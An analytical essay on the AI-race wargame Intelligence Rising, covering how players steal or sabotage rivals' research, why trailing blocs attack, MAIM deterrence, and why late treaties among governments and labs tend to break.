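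Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first and largest part of training. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

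It is unclear how much this slowed Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that, in his team's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

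OpenAI's decision more closely matches the one in the game, because the company had a model ready and chose not to release it. Anthropic's delay is more like a pause before RTAI. Both cases show that companies in a competitive race sometimes accept a delay for safety, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the 43 games that real companies never do.

But in the game, deploying RTAI can win everything at once, and neither company was giving up a chance to end the race. OpenAI could expect to release another model soon, and Anthropic still planned to train its next one. The real delays were also much shorter than a round, since six weeks is about one-seventeenth of two years.

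OpenAI also had test results describing particular faults, which players usually lack, and it faced outside pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. A company in the game has no customers or staff who can object unless the players or the facilitator bring them in.

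The game's reasoning against waiting also has supporters in the real world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that stopping alone is unwise for a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly but only a 60% chance if a competitor does.

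A facilitator can make the final decision more like OpenAI's by testing a system before deployment and telling the team about a specific fault. The team could then release the system immediately or spend six weeks fixing the fault while its rivals keep working.

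## Spying, theft and sabotage

A team that has fallen behind in research can try to catch up by breaking into a rival's computers. From the early turns, players of Intelligence Rising use cyber power to steal or sabotage rivals' research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military strength often plays no major role until the endgame.

Hostile acts tend to begin with hacking because teams want information from their rivals more than anything else, and they can seek it secretly without starting a war. Companies have cyber power too, so all four teams can take part. Spying is common among both governments and companies, though governments do it more. AI research then makes spying easier, because the technology tree includes autonomous cyber weapons and AI that finds software flaws.

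The facilitators report that theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across their games. Players who had neglected security often realized only late in the game that a rival might have made hours of successful work worthless.

The facilitators don't say whether theft happened in all 43 games or how many attempts failed. Players steal a rival's research secrets, which the facilitators treat as equivalent to weights, so the games can't show how often players would steal weights in particular.

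Some spying relies on people rather than computers. In one of the facilitators' examples, the Chinese government bribes employees of Western AI companies to reveal secret research.

### Watching, copying and halting

"Cyberattack" can mean watching a rival's research, copying it or halting it, and each affects the race differently:

| Act | What the attacker gains | What the victim loses | Effect on the victim's lead |
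|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Knowledge of the rival's progress | Secrecy | None |
| Copying | The rival's research or finished system | Its advantage, but not its work | Disappears at once |
| Halting | Time to catch up | Progress | Shrinks if the attacker's own research succeeds |

Suppose Alphabet has cleared three levels of the technology tree and Tencent has cleared two. If Tencent only spies on Alphabet, it stays one level behind. If it copies Alphabet's research, it catches up immediately. If it halts Alphabet for a turn, it still has to clear the third level itself, which it has a 70% chance of doing with three dice.

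Spying can still affect what teams do next. In another of the facilitators' examples, China and Tencent learn, possibly by spying, that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI, and respond with a joint cyber operation. But a team could also learn that its rival is further behind than it feared, and decide it has time for safety work.

Copying lets another team deploy RTAI, which adds another system that might be unsafe. Halting a rival avoids this and could give everyone more time for safety work, but the victim is likely to notice and may strike back.

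Players don't always choose between sabotage and theft. China and Tencent's operation is meant to stop Alphabet's research or, if Alphabet succeeds, to put them in a position to steal the technology. A facilitator should ask what the players are trying to do before rolling the dice, because a successful operation could either delay Alphabet or give Tencent the same system.

### When a rival copies the weights on the last turn

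Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research late in the game while the other leads in cyber power. This can happen when China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power, while the American companies keep their lead in research.

Suppose the American bloc is ready to deploy an RTAI system that is 80% likely to be safe, and the Chinese bloc can't finish its own in time. On the last turn, the American bloc commits to deployment and the Chinese bloc secretly commits to copying the American system's weights. When the facilitator resolves the actions, the theft succeeds, so both blocs have RTAI and the American bloc loses its lead.

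Gruetzemacher and colleagues have seen games continue from here in several ways. Sometimes the blocs attack each other with cyber power or military force, and sometimes the shock leads them to negotiate. In other games nobody responds, and both blocs deploy and roll for safety. Teams can attack or negotiate only if the facilitator gives them time to react before the safety rolls, so it helps to decide before the session whether to allow that time.

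If both blocs deploy, the chances depend on how the facilitator handles the copied system:

| Situation | American bloc wins | Chinese bloc wins | Everyone loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Theft, with a separate roll for each system | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| Theft, with one roll for both systems | 80% | 80% | 20% |

With separate rolls, the American bloc loses 16 percentage points from the theft and the Chinese bloc gains 64. Chinese players who care only about winning should therefore attempt it even if it will probably fail, unless they have a better use for the action. Stronger defences make theft less likely to succeed, but they may not stop players from trying. A facilitator can discourage attempts by announcing each failure and taking a point of soft power from the team responsible.

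A single roll makes more sense if the thief deploys an exact copy, which would have the same flaws as the original. If the thief alters the system or leaves out some of its safety measures, separate rolls are more realistic. The facilitators found that using cyber power late in the game makes a bad outcome for the world more likely. Rolling separately for each system may cause some of that effect.

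The blocs can gain from negotiating. If they agree to deploy only one system, the chance of a safe ending rises back to 80%. If they share their safety research and make each system 90% safe, the chance that both are safe is 81%, and both blocs can win. They may have only a few minutes to reach an agreement.

Occasionally cyber power decides the game before anyone reaches RTAI, because one side has gained an overwhelming advantage.

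### Why a shared defence can fail

Governments and companies that expect an attack sometimes use an action to pool their cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a theft can still succeed even when the pooled defenders are as strong as the attacker, because the result depends on dice.

Suppose both sides roll, and the attacker needs more successes than the defenders. An attacker with six dice then has the following chances:

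| Defenders' dice | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 9 | 21% |
| 12 | 10% |

Two teams with three dice each can cut the risk of theft from 63% to 38% by pooling their dice. But the thief needs to succeed only once, and a second attempt the next turn raises its overall chance to 62%.

Attackers can also join forces. In one of the facilitators' examples, the American government and Microsoft together target a secret Tencent project. If a second attacker with six dice joins the first, their chance of success against the pooled defence rises to 77%, higher than the first attacker's chance before the defenders pooled.

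Pooling also takes an action that a team could have used for something else, and it can't protect research that a rival has already copied. It may not help against a bribed employee, since the facilitators treat traditional spying as a use of soft or hard power.

### Honest in public, deceptive in secret

In most games, most teams secretly use underhanded tactics while presenting themselves as honest and criticising other teams' unethical behaviour. For instance, a company may sign a treaty and secretly continue the research it promised to stop.

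Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this is to be expected because the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning one team's gain is another's loss. The game isn't quite zero-sum, since everyone loses if a system is unsafe or global stability collapses. But the victory conditions do set the teams against each other, and the rules on actions make deception easy. A team can use its public action to improve its reputation and its secret action to undermine a rival. It also has little reputation to protect once the game is over.

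American companies act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. The facilitators attribute this to Chinese companies' readiness to support the state when asked. Chinese companies also plan their turns with their government, which leaves them few chances to hide anything from it. An American company that is bargaining with its government can gain from hiding its actions.

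American companies do some of their secret work with their government's knowledge. When a company and the government make a deal on autonomous weapons, the company often does the research in secret, and both conceal it.

The American government could check on companies by auditing their laboratories. The facilitators see the amount of deception as a reason for rigorous audits, but players rarely prioritize them. This may be because an audit uses one of the government's two actions. A facilitator could test this by offering each government one free audit per turn.

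In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues found that players could sometimes excuse espionage and sabotage when a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion, made cooperation necessary. They had run only a few of these games, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Cyber power and hard power

A large gap between the American and Chinese blocs in either cyber or hard power makes a safe deployment of RTAI less likely. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up hard power can be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams build up hard power in public but can often build up cyber power in secret, and because players in many games felt that using cyber power broke fewer norms.

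A team that sees a rival's army growing can strengthen its own forces or propose talks. If the rival is secretly building up cyber power, the team may learn of it only when an attack succeeds. Secret actions also create suspicion, which may lead teams to arm themselves against threats that don't exist.

The weaker norms against cyber operations make players more likely to use their cyber power. Someone who would never order an air strike may be willing to steal a rival's research. But most players were young and well educated, and real officials might judge cyber operations differently.

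Another reason may be that cyber power can transfer a lead from one team to another, while military force mostly slows or destroys research. A strong cyber rival would therefore worry the leading team even if it built up that power publicly.

The facilitators' observation is about building up power and doesn't mean that a military attack is less harmful than a cyberattack. The observation also depends partly on how they ran the game, since a facilitator could let teams use their secret action for a military build-up too.

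Running the games has left the facilitators very worried about theft. They consider a failure to secure AI systems one of the most likely triggers of conventional or even nuclear war late in an AI race. They compare the theft of a leading AI project to Nazi Germany seizing the main American atomic weapons sites in 1944. That was physically impossible, but they argue that stealing an AI project is more plausible because the thief only needs to take information. The games can't confirm this judgement about the real world.

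### Changing the rules

Several rules encourage theft or make it more damaging. A facilitator could change them one at a time, and would probably see the following:

| Current rule | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teams can build up cyber power in secret | Announce every increase | Rivals improve their defences earlier, and theft surprises fewer teams |
| One score covers both attack and defence | Use two scores | Teams can protect their research without appearing to threaten anyone |
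| A large enough lead in cyber power wins the game | Remove this way to win | Governments have less reason to build up more than they need |
| A thief can use a stolen system immediately | Make the thief wait a turn | Theft on the last turn no longer erases a lead, so teams try it earlier |
| Dice decide whether an attack succeeds | Let the side with the higher score win, and the defenders win ties | Pooling works whenever it closes the gap |

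Using separate scores for security and theft may matter most for teams that only want to defend themselves. With a single score, a company that improves its security also gets better at stealing, and its rivals can't tell which it intended.

A drawback of removing the dice is that teams might compete even harder for cyber power, because the stronger side would know that its attack was bound to succeed and the weaker side would know that its own was bound to fail.

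A facilitator can also test whether secrecy explains why cyber power is more destabilising than hard power. In some games, teams would have to build up both in public, and in others they could build up both in secret. If cyber power were still more destabilising when everyone could see it, secrecy couldn't be the whole explanation. The facilitator would need to decide beforehand how to measure instability, for example by counting the hostile actions in the two turns after each build-up.

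## Attacks by the side that is behind

A runner-up that can't steal the leader's system may try to stop the leader from deploying it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this happened in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising. The attacker was usually a bloc, either China with its company or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. The facilitators call these teams "bad losers", but attacking is often a sensible choice for them.

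### How often players use force

| Event | How often | When |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | Quite a few games | Endgame |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip plants | Around a third of the more recent games | Sometimes before the endgame |
| A team uses nuclear weapons | A few games | Endgame |

An "attack" by the runner-up can be a cyber operation, like the one by China and Tencent against Alphabet. The summary of the 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues refers instead to military action by the "loser". Neither version separates cyber operations from military action, so armed attacks may be much rarer than the first row suggests. The facilitators don't say how many games they count as recent, so the figure for Taiwan doesn't apply to all 43 games.

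When hard power does matter before the endgame, the cause is usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China.

### Why a promise isn't enough

The side that is behind expects to lose its independence to the winner's AI. In the games, the RTAI system spreads the winner's values, which are Chinese if China wins and Western if the United States wins. Without a treaty that protects other states, players can see a rival's deployment as a threat to their country's existence and feel justified in attacking.

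Good safety work by the leader doesn't remove the other side's fear that the leader's values will become permanent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have frequently seen strong safety efforts fail in these games because a state that was behind started a conflict to prevent this.

The leader could promise to leave the runner-up alone, but it would be free to break that promise once it had RTAI. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one is growing stronger and can't bind itself to respect the settlement later. The declining state then attacks while it still has a chance, even if neither side wants war for its own sake.

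Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. A rising state can offer only limited concessions before the shift. If the other side expects to lose more than that from the shift, no offer will satisfy it.

This problem is extreme in Intelligence Rising, because one deployment can shift power as much as the industrial revolution did. The game usually ends after that deployment, so there is no later round in which the winner can keep its promises or others can punish it for breaking them.

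Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war, each expecting to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Players face a similar problem when teams hide their research.

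### The decision to attack

The following model uses invented numbers. The runner-up values its independence at 1 and losing it at 0. If it does nothing, the leader deploys RTAI, and the runner-up keeps its independence with probability *g*.

If the runner-up attacks, it stops the deployment with probability 0.5. The rivalry then continues, which is worth 0.9 because the same danger may return. If the attack fails, the runner-up loses its independence. Fighting costs 0.15 in either case, so attacking is worth:

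0.5 × 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.30

Doing nothing is worth *g*, so the runner-up should attack if it puts its chance of keeping its independence below 30%. The leader's promise therefore doesn't have to be fully believable. If the runner-up thinks there is a 35% chance that the leader will keep its word, it does better to wait.

The threshold depends on what happens after a failed attack. If the leader treats the runner-up no worse than if the runner-up had not attacked, attacking is worth 0.30 + 0.5 × *g*, and the runner-up should attack whenever *g* is below 0.60. A facilitator who imposes only light consequences for failed attacks should therefore expect more attacks.

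The model may also explain why teams wait until the endgame to attack. If *g* is 0.20 but the runner-up still has a 40% chance of catching up, which would preserve the rivalry, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.48, more than the 0.30 from attacking. Once the runner-up has no chance of catching up, waiting is worth only 0.20, so attacking is the better choice.

The victory conditions make an attack even more attractive. Players who care only about winning get nothing from a rival's victory, even if their country keeps its independence. They also don't face the consequences of a war that starts minutes before the game ends. For these players, almost any attack with some chance of success is better than waiting. A facilitator can reduce this effect by awarding points for independence and subtracting points for war damage.

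### What sets off an attack

The runner-up has to know that the leader is close to RTAI, which it may learn from published research or by spying. Secrecy can protect the leader for a while, but a rival that discovers a secret project late has less time to catch up or negotiate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players can reasonably expect a cyberattack in response to a one-sided attempt to reach RTAI.

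A rival government may also use military force if the leading companies neglect safety and it takes the danger more seriously or puts its national security first. Such attacks more commonly come from China, when the race has narrowed to two American companies that ignore or minimise safety. When both governments leave the companies alone, China sometimes responds violently to the faster progress of Western companies.

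In the model, the runner-up has less reason to wait if the leader's system might be unsafe, because an unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending. Suppose *g* is 0.35. If the leader's system is certain to be safe, waiting is worth 0.35 and the runner-up should wait. If the system is only 80% likely to be safe, waiting is worth 0.28 and the runner-up should attack. Safety work that a rival can see may therefore prevent some attacks, although it can't help if the rival mainly fears domination.

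Autonomous weapons can destabilise a game before the endgame. Members of the company team argue over the American government's requests for them, and the team sometimes refuses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider these weapons inherently destabilising but don't explain how they lead to attacks in the games. They may do so by putting fewer soldiers at risk, which lowers the cost of attacking. If that cost falls from 0.15 to 0.05 in the model, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

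### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Taiwan matters in the game because American AI companies depend on chips made there by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China may blockade the island's exports, or invade and take over TSMC's plants. In around a third of the more recent games, China acted towards Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its actions led to the seizure of the plants.

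A seizure sets American and other Western companies back significantly, since they can then buy chips only from plants elsewhere. China may also gain computing power if it can restart production. A blockade slows American research too. In one of the facilitators' examples, the American response to a blockade lowers global stability even though the two sides contain the escalation.

Yet the facilitators also say that Taiwan doesn't usually decide the game, and that disruption slows AI progress without stopping it. For example, suppose Alphabet has two levels left to clear, needs one success for each, and loses half of its six research dice when China takes the plants. Its chance of clearing a level in one turn falls from 91% to 70%, and the average time it needs to clear both levels rises from 2.2 turns to 2.8, a delay of a little over a year. That could let a close rival finish first, but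 it wouldn't be enough for one that was far behind.

The real effect could be larger. The facilitators had assumed that TSMC's planned American plant would open in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote their paper they expected 2028. They also expected it to produce far fewer chips than the plants in Taiwan. A facilitator should update these assumptions before a session, because they determine how much China gains from an invasion.

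The cause of a war over Taiwan is also harder to identify. The island's status was in dispute long before the AI race, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Players may invade for the chips, for the territory or because they think a Chinese president would. The facilitator should ask the team why it invaded and record the answer.

### What war does to safety

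According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improves the endgame and generally makes safe deployment less likely. It destroys data centres and safety research, and reduces the number of researchers. It also gives teams a strong reason to deploy quickly, before an enemy can stop them.

An attack could make a safe ending more likely by delaying an unsafe system, but a failed attack could make it less likely by causing the leader to rush. Suppose the leader's system is 80% likely to be safe without an attack and 60% likely to be safe after a failed one. If the attack succeeds half the time, the overall chance of a safe ending is 0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × 0.6, where *x* is the chance that the system somebody eventually deploys after a successful attack is safe. Even if that later system is certain to be safe, the total is 80%, the same as without an attack.

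An attack on a much less safe system could improve the odds, so the facilitators' "never" doesn't have to hold. It also rests on their judgement of how each game would have ended without the war, which nobody could observe. Wars may break out mainly in games that are already going badly, and the facilitators decided what each attack destroyed.

The few games in which nuclear weapons were used are even harder to interpret. The facilitators don't say who used the weapons or why, but they mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose decisions during the Cold War probably prevented nuclear conflict. A team of two or three players has no such officers below it. The facilitator could represent them by requiring a separate roll for whether commanders carry out a nuclear order, much like the extra checks on nationalisation in the United States.

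### Would real governments attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the side that is behind would attack. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack may not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

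But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Players don't have the first of these doubts, because the technology tree shows them that RTAI is possible and which level leads to it. A team can therefore be confident that its rival is about to transform the world, whereas a real government would have to infer this from incomplete intelligence. A facilitator could restore some of the uncertainty by hiding the top of the tree or by making some apparent breakthroughs unimportant.

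It is also uncertain whether the winner could end a nuclear-armed rival's independence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that it probably couldn't. To disarm its rival, the winner would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, using a plan it could never fully test. The rival could add decoys and keep its command systems off outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence might not stop the rival from smuggling in a bomb. Fearon's example is North Korea, which is far weaker than the United States but quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

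If Fearon is right, *g* is high for China and the United States, and neither has a good reason to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, instead assumes that the first state to obtain AGI that obeys it dominates its rival completely, so the loser can't retaliate as it could after a nuclear strike. Players' decisions may depend on which assumption they make, so the facilitator should tell them before the game whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country after a rival deploys RTAI.

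Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of losing everything could lead to war. He describes three ways to avert an attack, each of which changes a different number in the model. Suppose *g* is 0.20, so the runner-up would otherwise attack:

| Approach | Example of the change | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
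| Protect the AI project | The attack's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | Attacking is worth only 0.12 | Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for weak points |
| Threaten retaliation | The cost of attacking rises from 0.15 to 0.30 | Attacking is worth only 0.15 | An attacker may hope to remain anonymous |
| Reassure the rival | *g* rises from 0.20 to 0.35 | Waiting is worth more than attacking | The leader may later break its promise |

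Mueller adds that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies develop AGI first, steal what it needs and try to put the technology to better use. Players can similarly copy a rival's research, but the game usually ends before they can benefit from following. Continuing the game for a few rounds after RTAI would make this strategy more realistic.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

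A threat might make an attack unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each state doesn't try to dominate the others through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. For stability, each side must see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Neither condition holds reliably in Intelligence Rising, because teams can hide their research and attacks can fail.

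Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state using MAIM threatens to act before its rival builds superintelligence, because it might be unable to retaliate afterward.

A credible threat may still fail to deter. Suppose the leader values being the only side with RTAI at 1 and continued rivalry at 0.6, and ignores the risk that its system is unsafe. If it stops, it gets 0.6. If it continues, the runner-up attacks and succeeds half the time, so the leader gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, minus any damage beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters the leader only if that extra damage exceeds 0.20.

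If sabotage only halts the project, the leading side might as well continue and see whether the attack fails. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise this objection, arguing that stopping voluntarily sets a state back about as much as being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leading side continues, because that side would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and the early, limited attacks would warn it of worse to come. They also doubt that a state would persist whatever the consequences.

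More damaging attacks would deter the leader more strongly but would also make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that sabotage was too dangerous, and the United States might treat China's threats as a bluff.

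They also doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances gradually, and a state may hide its data centres or misjudge what a rival's system can do. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states treat fully automated AI research as a clear reason for sabotage, and argue that deterrence can work even if the exact limit is somewhat ambiguous. David Abecassis, who sets out the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months or years.

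Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. So in the game, the defences that prevent theft could push a desperate runner-up towards military force. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid strengthening their defences in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

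### Testing the threat in a game

It is unclear whether any published game has tested MAIM. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor Wildeford and Delaney cite one. All 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising took place before the proposal appeared, and they show only that runners-up sometimes carry out attacks. If a threat worked, there would be no attack for the facilitators to remember, and they don't report how often a leader backed down. Their form also grouped military threats and military actions under one theme.

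To test the proposal, a facilitator could let each bloc announce, before anyone commits to actions, what level of research it won't tolerate and how it will respond. Some groups would play with all research public and others with secret research. The facilitator would record each threat, whether the leader stopped, and whether the other bloc carried out its threat. If visibility matters as much as the proposal suggests, leaders should stop more often when research is public.

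The technology tree makes this test easier than the real problem because its levels provide clear limits. But in a two-year round, a leader may cross the limit and deploy before anyone can respond, so the last rounds should be shorter. The facilitator should also offer a shared victory if everyone stops, because the usual victory conditions alone would bias the test against deterrence.

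## Agreements: how they are reached and how they break

Rivals can also avoid a fight by agreeing to slow down or to develop RTAI together. Only a few of the 43 games produced such an agreement, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defections were common. Races often led to talks in the endgame, especially when players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders realistically. But under time pressure, players usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When teams signed an agreement at the last minute, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyber operations or armed conflict.

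### Three kinds of agreement

Teams made more limited deals much more readily:

| Parties | Typical agreement | How often | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A joint organisation for AI safety | Fairly common | Mid-game |
| A government and its own companies | Nationalisation or a public-private partnership | Governments often try | Mostly late game |
| Both governments, with the companies' support | A treaty to slow down or share RTAI | A few games | Talks often start in the endgame |

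Companies that work together on safety can share its cost. The facilitators have come to accept that laboratories and states won't contribute equally, but they think a safety agreement is worth having even if some members do little.

Governments usually brought about cooperation by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. China had more success in organising safe development within its own bloc, largely because its government could easily take over companies. Its arrangements also held up better when something unexpected happened in the endgame. The American team might buy a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or set up a partnership. It very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which the facilitators describe as a way for federal agencies to take control of companies critical to national security. By the late game, the companies had enough money and influence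 to avoid its use.

A deal within one bloc settles who is in charge there, but it gives the other bloc no reason to stop racing. It may even alarm the other bloc, since a nationalised company adds to its government's power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think combining nationalisation with an international agreement offers the best chance of success. Only a few games had both, and even in those, deception could break the agreement.

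### The defection check

After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can run an optional defection check, in which each party secretly says whether it complies. The facilitator also tells the parties how easy it would be to cheat, which depends on how much effort they put into verifying each other's compliance. Usually at least one party defects, and it tends to be a team with a lot of AI R&D capacity.

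It doesn't take much bad faith to produce this result. If each of *n* parties complies with probability *q*, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − *q*ⁿ:

| Chance that each party complies | At least one of two defects | At least one of four defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.84 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 94% |

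With four parties, at least one is more likely than not to defect if each party's probability of complying, *q*, is below about 0.84. If each team kept its word five times out of six, slightly more than half of their treaties would still break. For a 90% chance that all four comply, *q* has to be about 0.97.

One unreliable team can be enough to break an agreement. If three teams comply with probability 0.95 and the team with the most research capacity complies with probability 0.5, the chance of at least one defection is 57%. Negotiators should therefore give most of their attention to the team that could gain the most by cheating.

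In practice, the parties' decisions affect each other. A Chinese company that plans its turns with its government will probably make the same choice, so a treaty among four teams may depend on only two or three separate decisions, which makes it more likely to hold than the last column suggests. But a team that expects someone else to cheat has less reason to comply, so suspicion can lead several teams to defect at once.

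The agreement also has to last. If the facilitator repeats the check every turn and each of four parties complies with probability 0.95, the chance that no party defects is 81% over one turn and 54% over three.

The check may itself cause some defections, because it offers cheating as an option to players who might not have thought of it. A facilitator could instead assume that every team complies unless it uses its secret action to cheat. Players would then have to think of cheating themselves and give up other uses of that action.

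### Why late talks fail

In the endgame, the players have a few minutes to settle who may deploy RTAI, what the others get in return and how anyone would check. These questions are hard even when everyone agrees about the danger. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that in real negotiations, the United States and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about which of them should keep the lead, who should set the limits and who should inspect sites linked to the military. Washington would probably reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

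The balance of power affects who can get a deal in these games too. In two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a pause succeeded when the American government wanted one, but China couldn't bring one about by itself.

Late agreements are also easier to cheat on, because a defector needs less time. Suppose a team values a secret victory at 1, getting caught at 0 and keeping the agreement at 0.6. Inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it in each turn of secret research, and its research always succeeds:

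| Turns of secret research needed to reach RTAI | Chance of finishing before anyone notices | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Defect |
| 2 | 49% | Comply |
| 3 | 34% | Comply |

The same inspections that fail in the last turn would therefore protect an agreement made earlier, but only if the treaty stops research at least two turns short of RTAI. If it lets every team advance to the edge of the last level and wait there, each will be one turn from winning and will again gain by cheating.

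Players may also want to see whether a partner keeps small promises before they rely on a large one, and there is no time for this in the endgame.

### What the good endings had in common

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the best chance of a good outcome came when players recognised early how much was at stake, built trust over years of game time, and eventually signed an agreement with rigorous verification. The agreement had to bind companies as well as governments. Before signing, players could cooperate by sharing research findings, coordinating safety research or adopting common regulations. Pausing before reaching RTAI also helped.

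A group could work up to a treaty in stages. For example, both governments might publish a piece of safety research in turn two, let each other inspect one laboratory in turn three, and agree in turn four to stop at the current level of the technology tree, with inspections every turn. A team that cheats on an early step reveals its intentions while the others can still respond.

The facilitators base their optimism on what they call a handful of games. As with the pauses, these groups may have contained more cooperative players. Three turns also cover six years in the game but take only about an hour and a half to play. Players who know each other from work or class may trust each other sooner than rival governments would, even if the governments had six real years.

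Shared risks gave the teams a basis for talks. The facilitators recommend starting with the most extreme dangers, since these threaten everyone. Yet few groups reached an agreement, although the players could see the shared danger in the falling global stability score. Knowing that everyone could lose was evidently not enough to make them trust each other.

### What would bind the winner?

The facilitators think the best outcomes often require guarantees of independence. If one RTAI system will end up dominant, the winner has to promise that both democratic and non-democratic governments will survive, or the side that is behind may attack. After years of running the game, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects Western states.

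Play usually stops at deployment, so the games can't show whether a winner would honour a guarantee. At most, the facilitators could see whether the guarantee calmed the other side before deployment.

Several arrangements might give the losing side more than the winner's word:

| Arrangement | What protects the losing side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the winner's system | The system's design | The losing side has to inspect highly secret work |
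| A separate RTAI system for each side | Its own system | Both systems have to be safe |
| One system that both sides build and control | A share of control | Each side has to give up its secrets and its chance to win alone |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China promises to let Western states develop their own RTAI, perhaps with some restrictions, if China develops it first. To trust this promise, the Western states would want technical measures in the Chinese system that made the promise binding. They would have to help develop those measures and then monitor the system's construction to confirm that China included them. Governments have never cooperated this closely on such sensitive national security technology.

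Separate systems would reduce the need for trust, but each would need its own safety roll, while a joint system would need only one. The facilitators mention an international project modeled on the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station, but the two governments would have to agree on whose values the system followed.

They would also have to define independence. A Chinese system might follow the government's principles on censorship and monitoring citizens. If China decided a separate Western system was too dangerous, Western states might keep their governments but have to rely on Chinese AI, which could limit what they could do with it. China would face the same problem if the United States won.

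Some states also want to change the status quo that a guarantee would preserve. The facilitators cite Russia's attempts to annex territory, China's claim to Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas. They don't know whether the danger from AI would make these disputes easier to settle.

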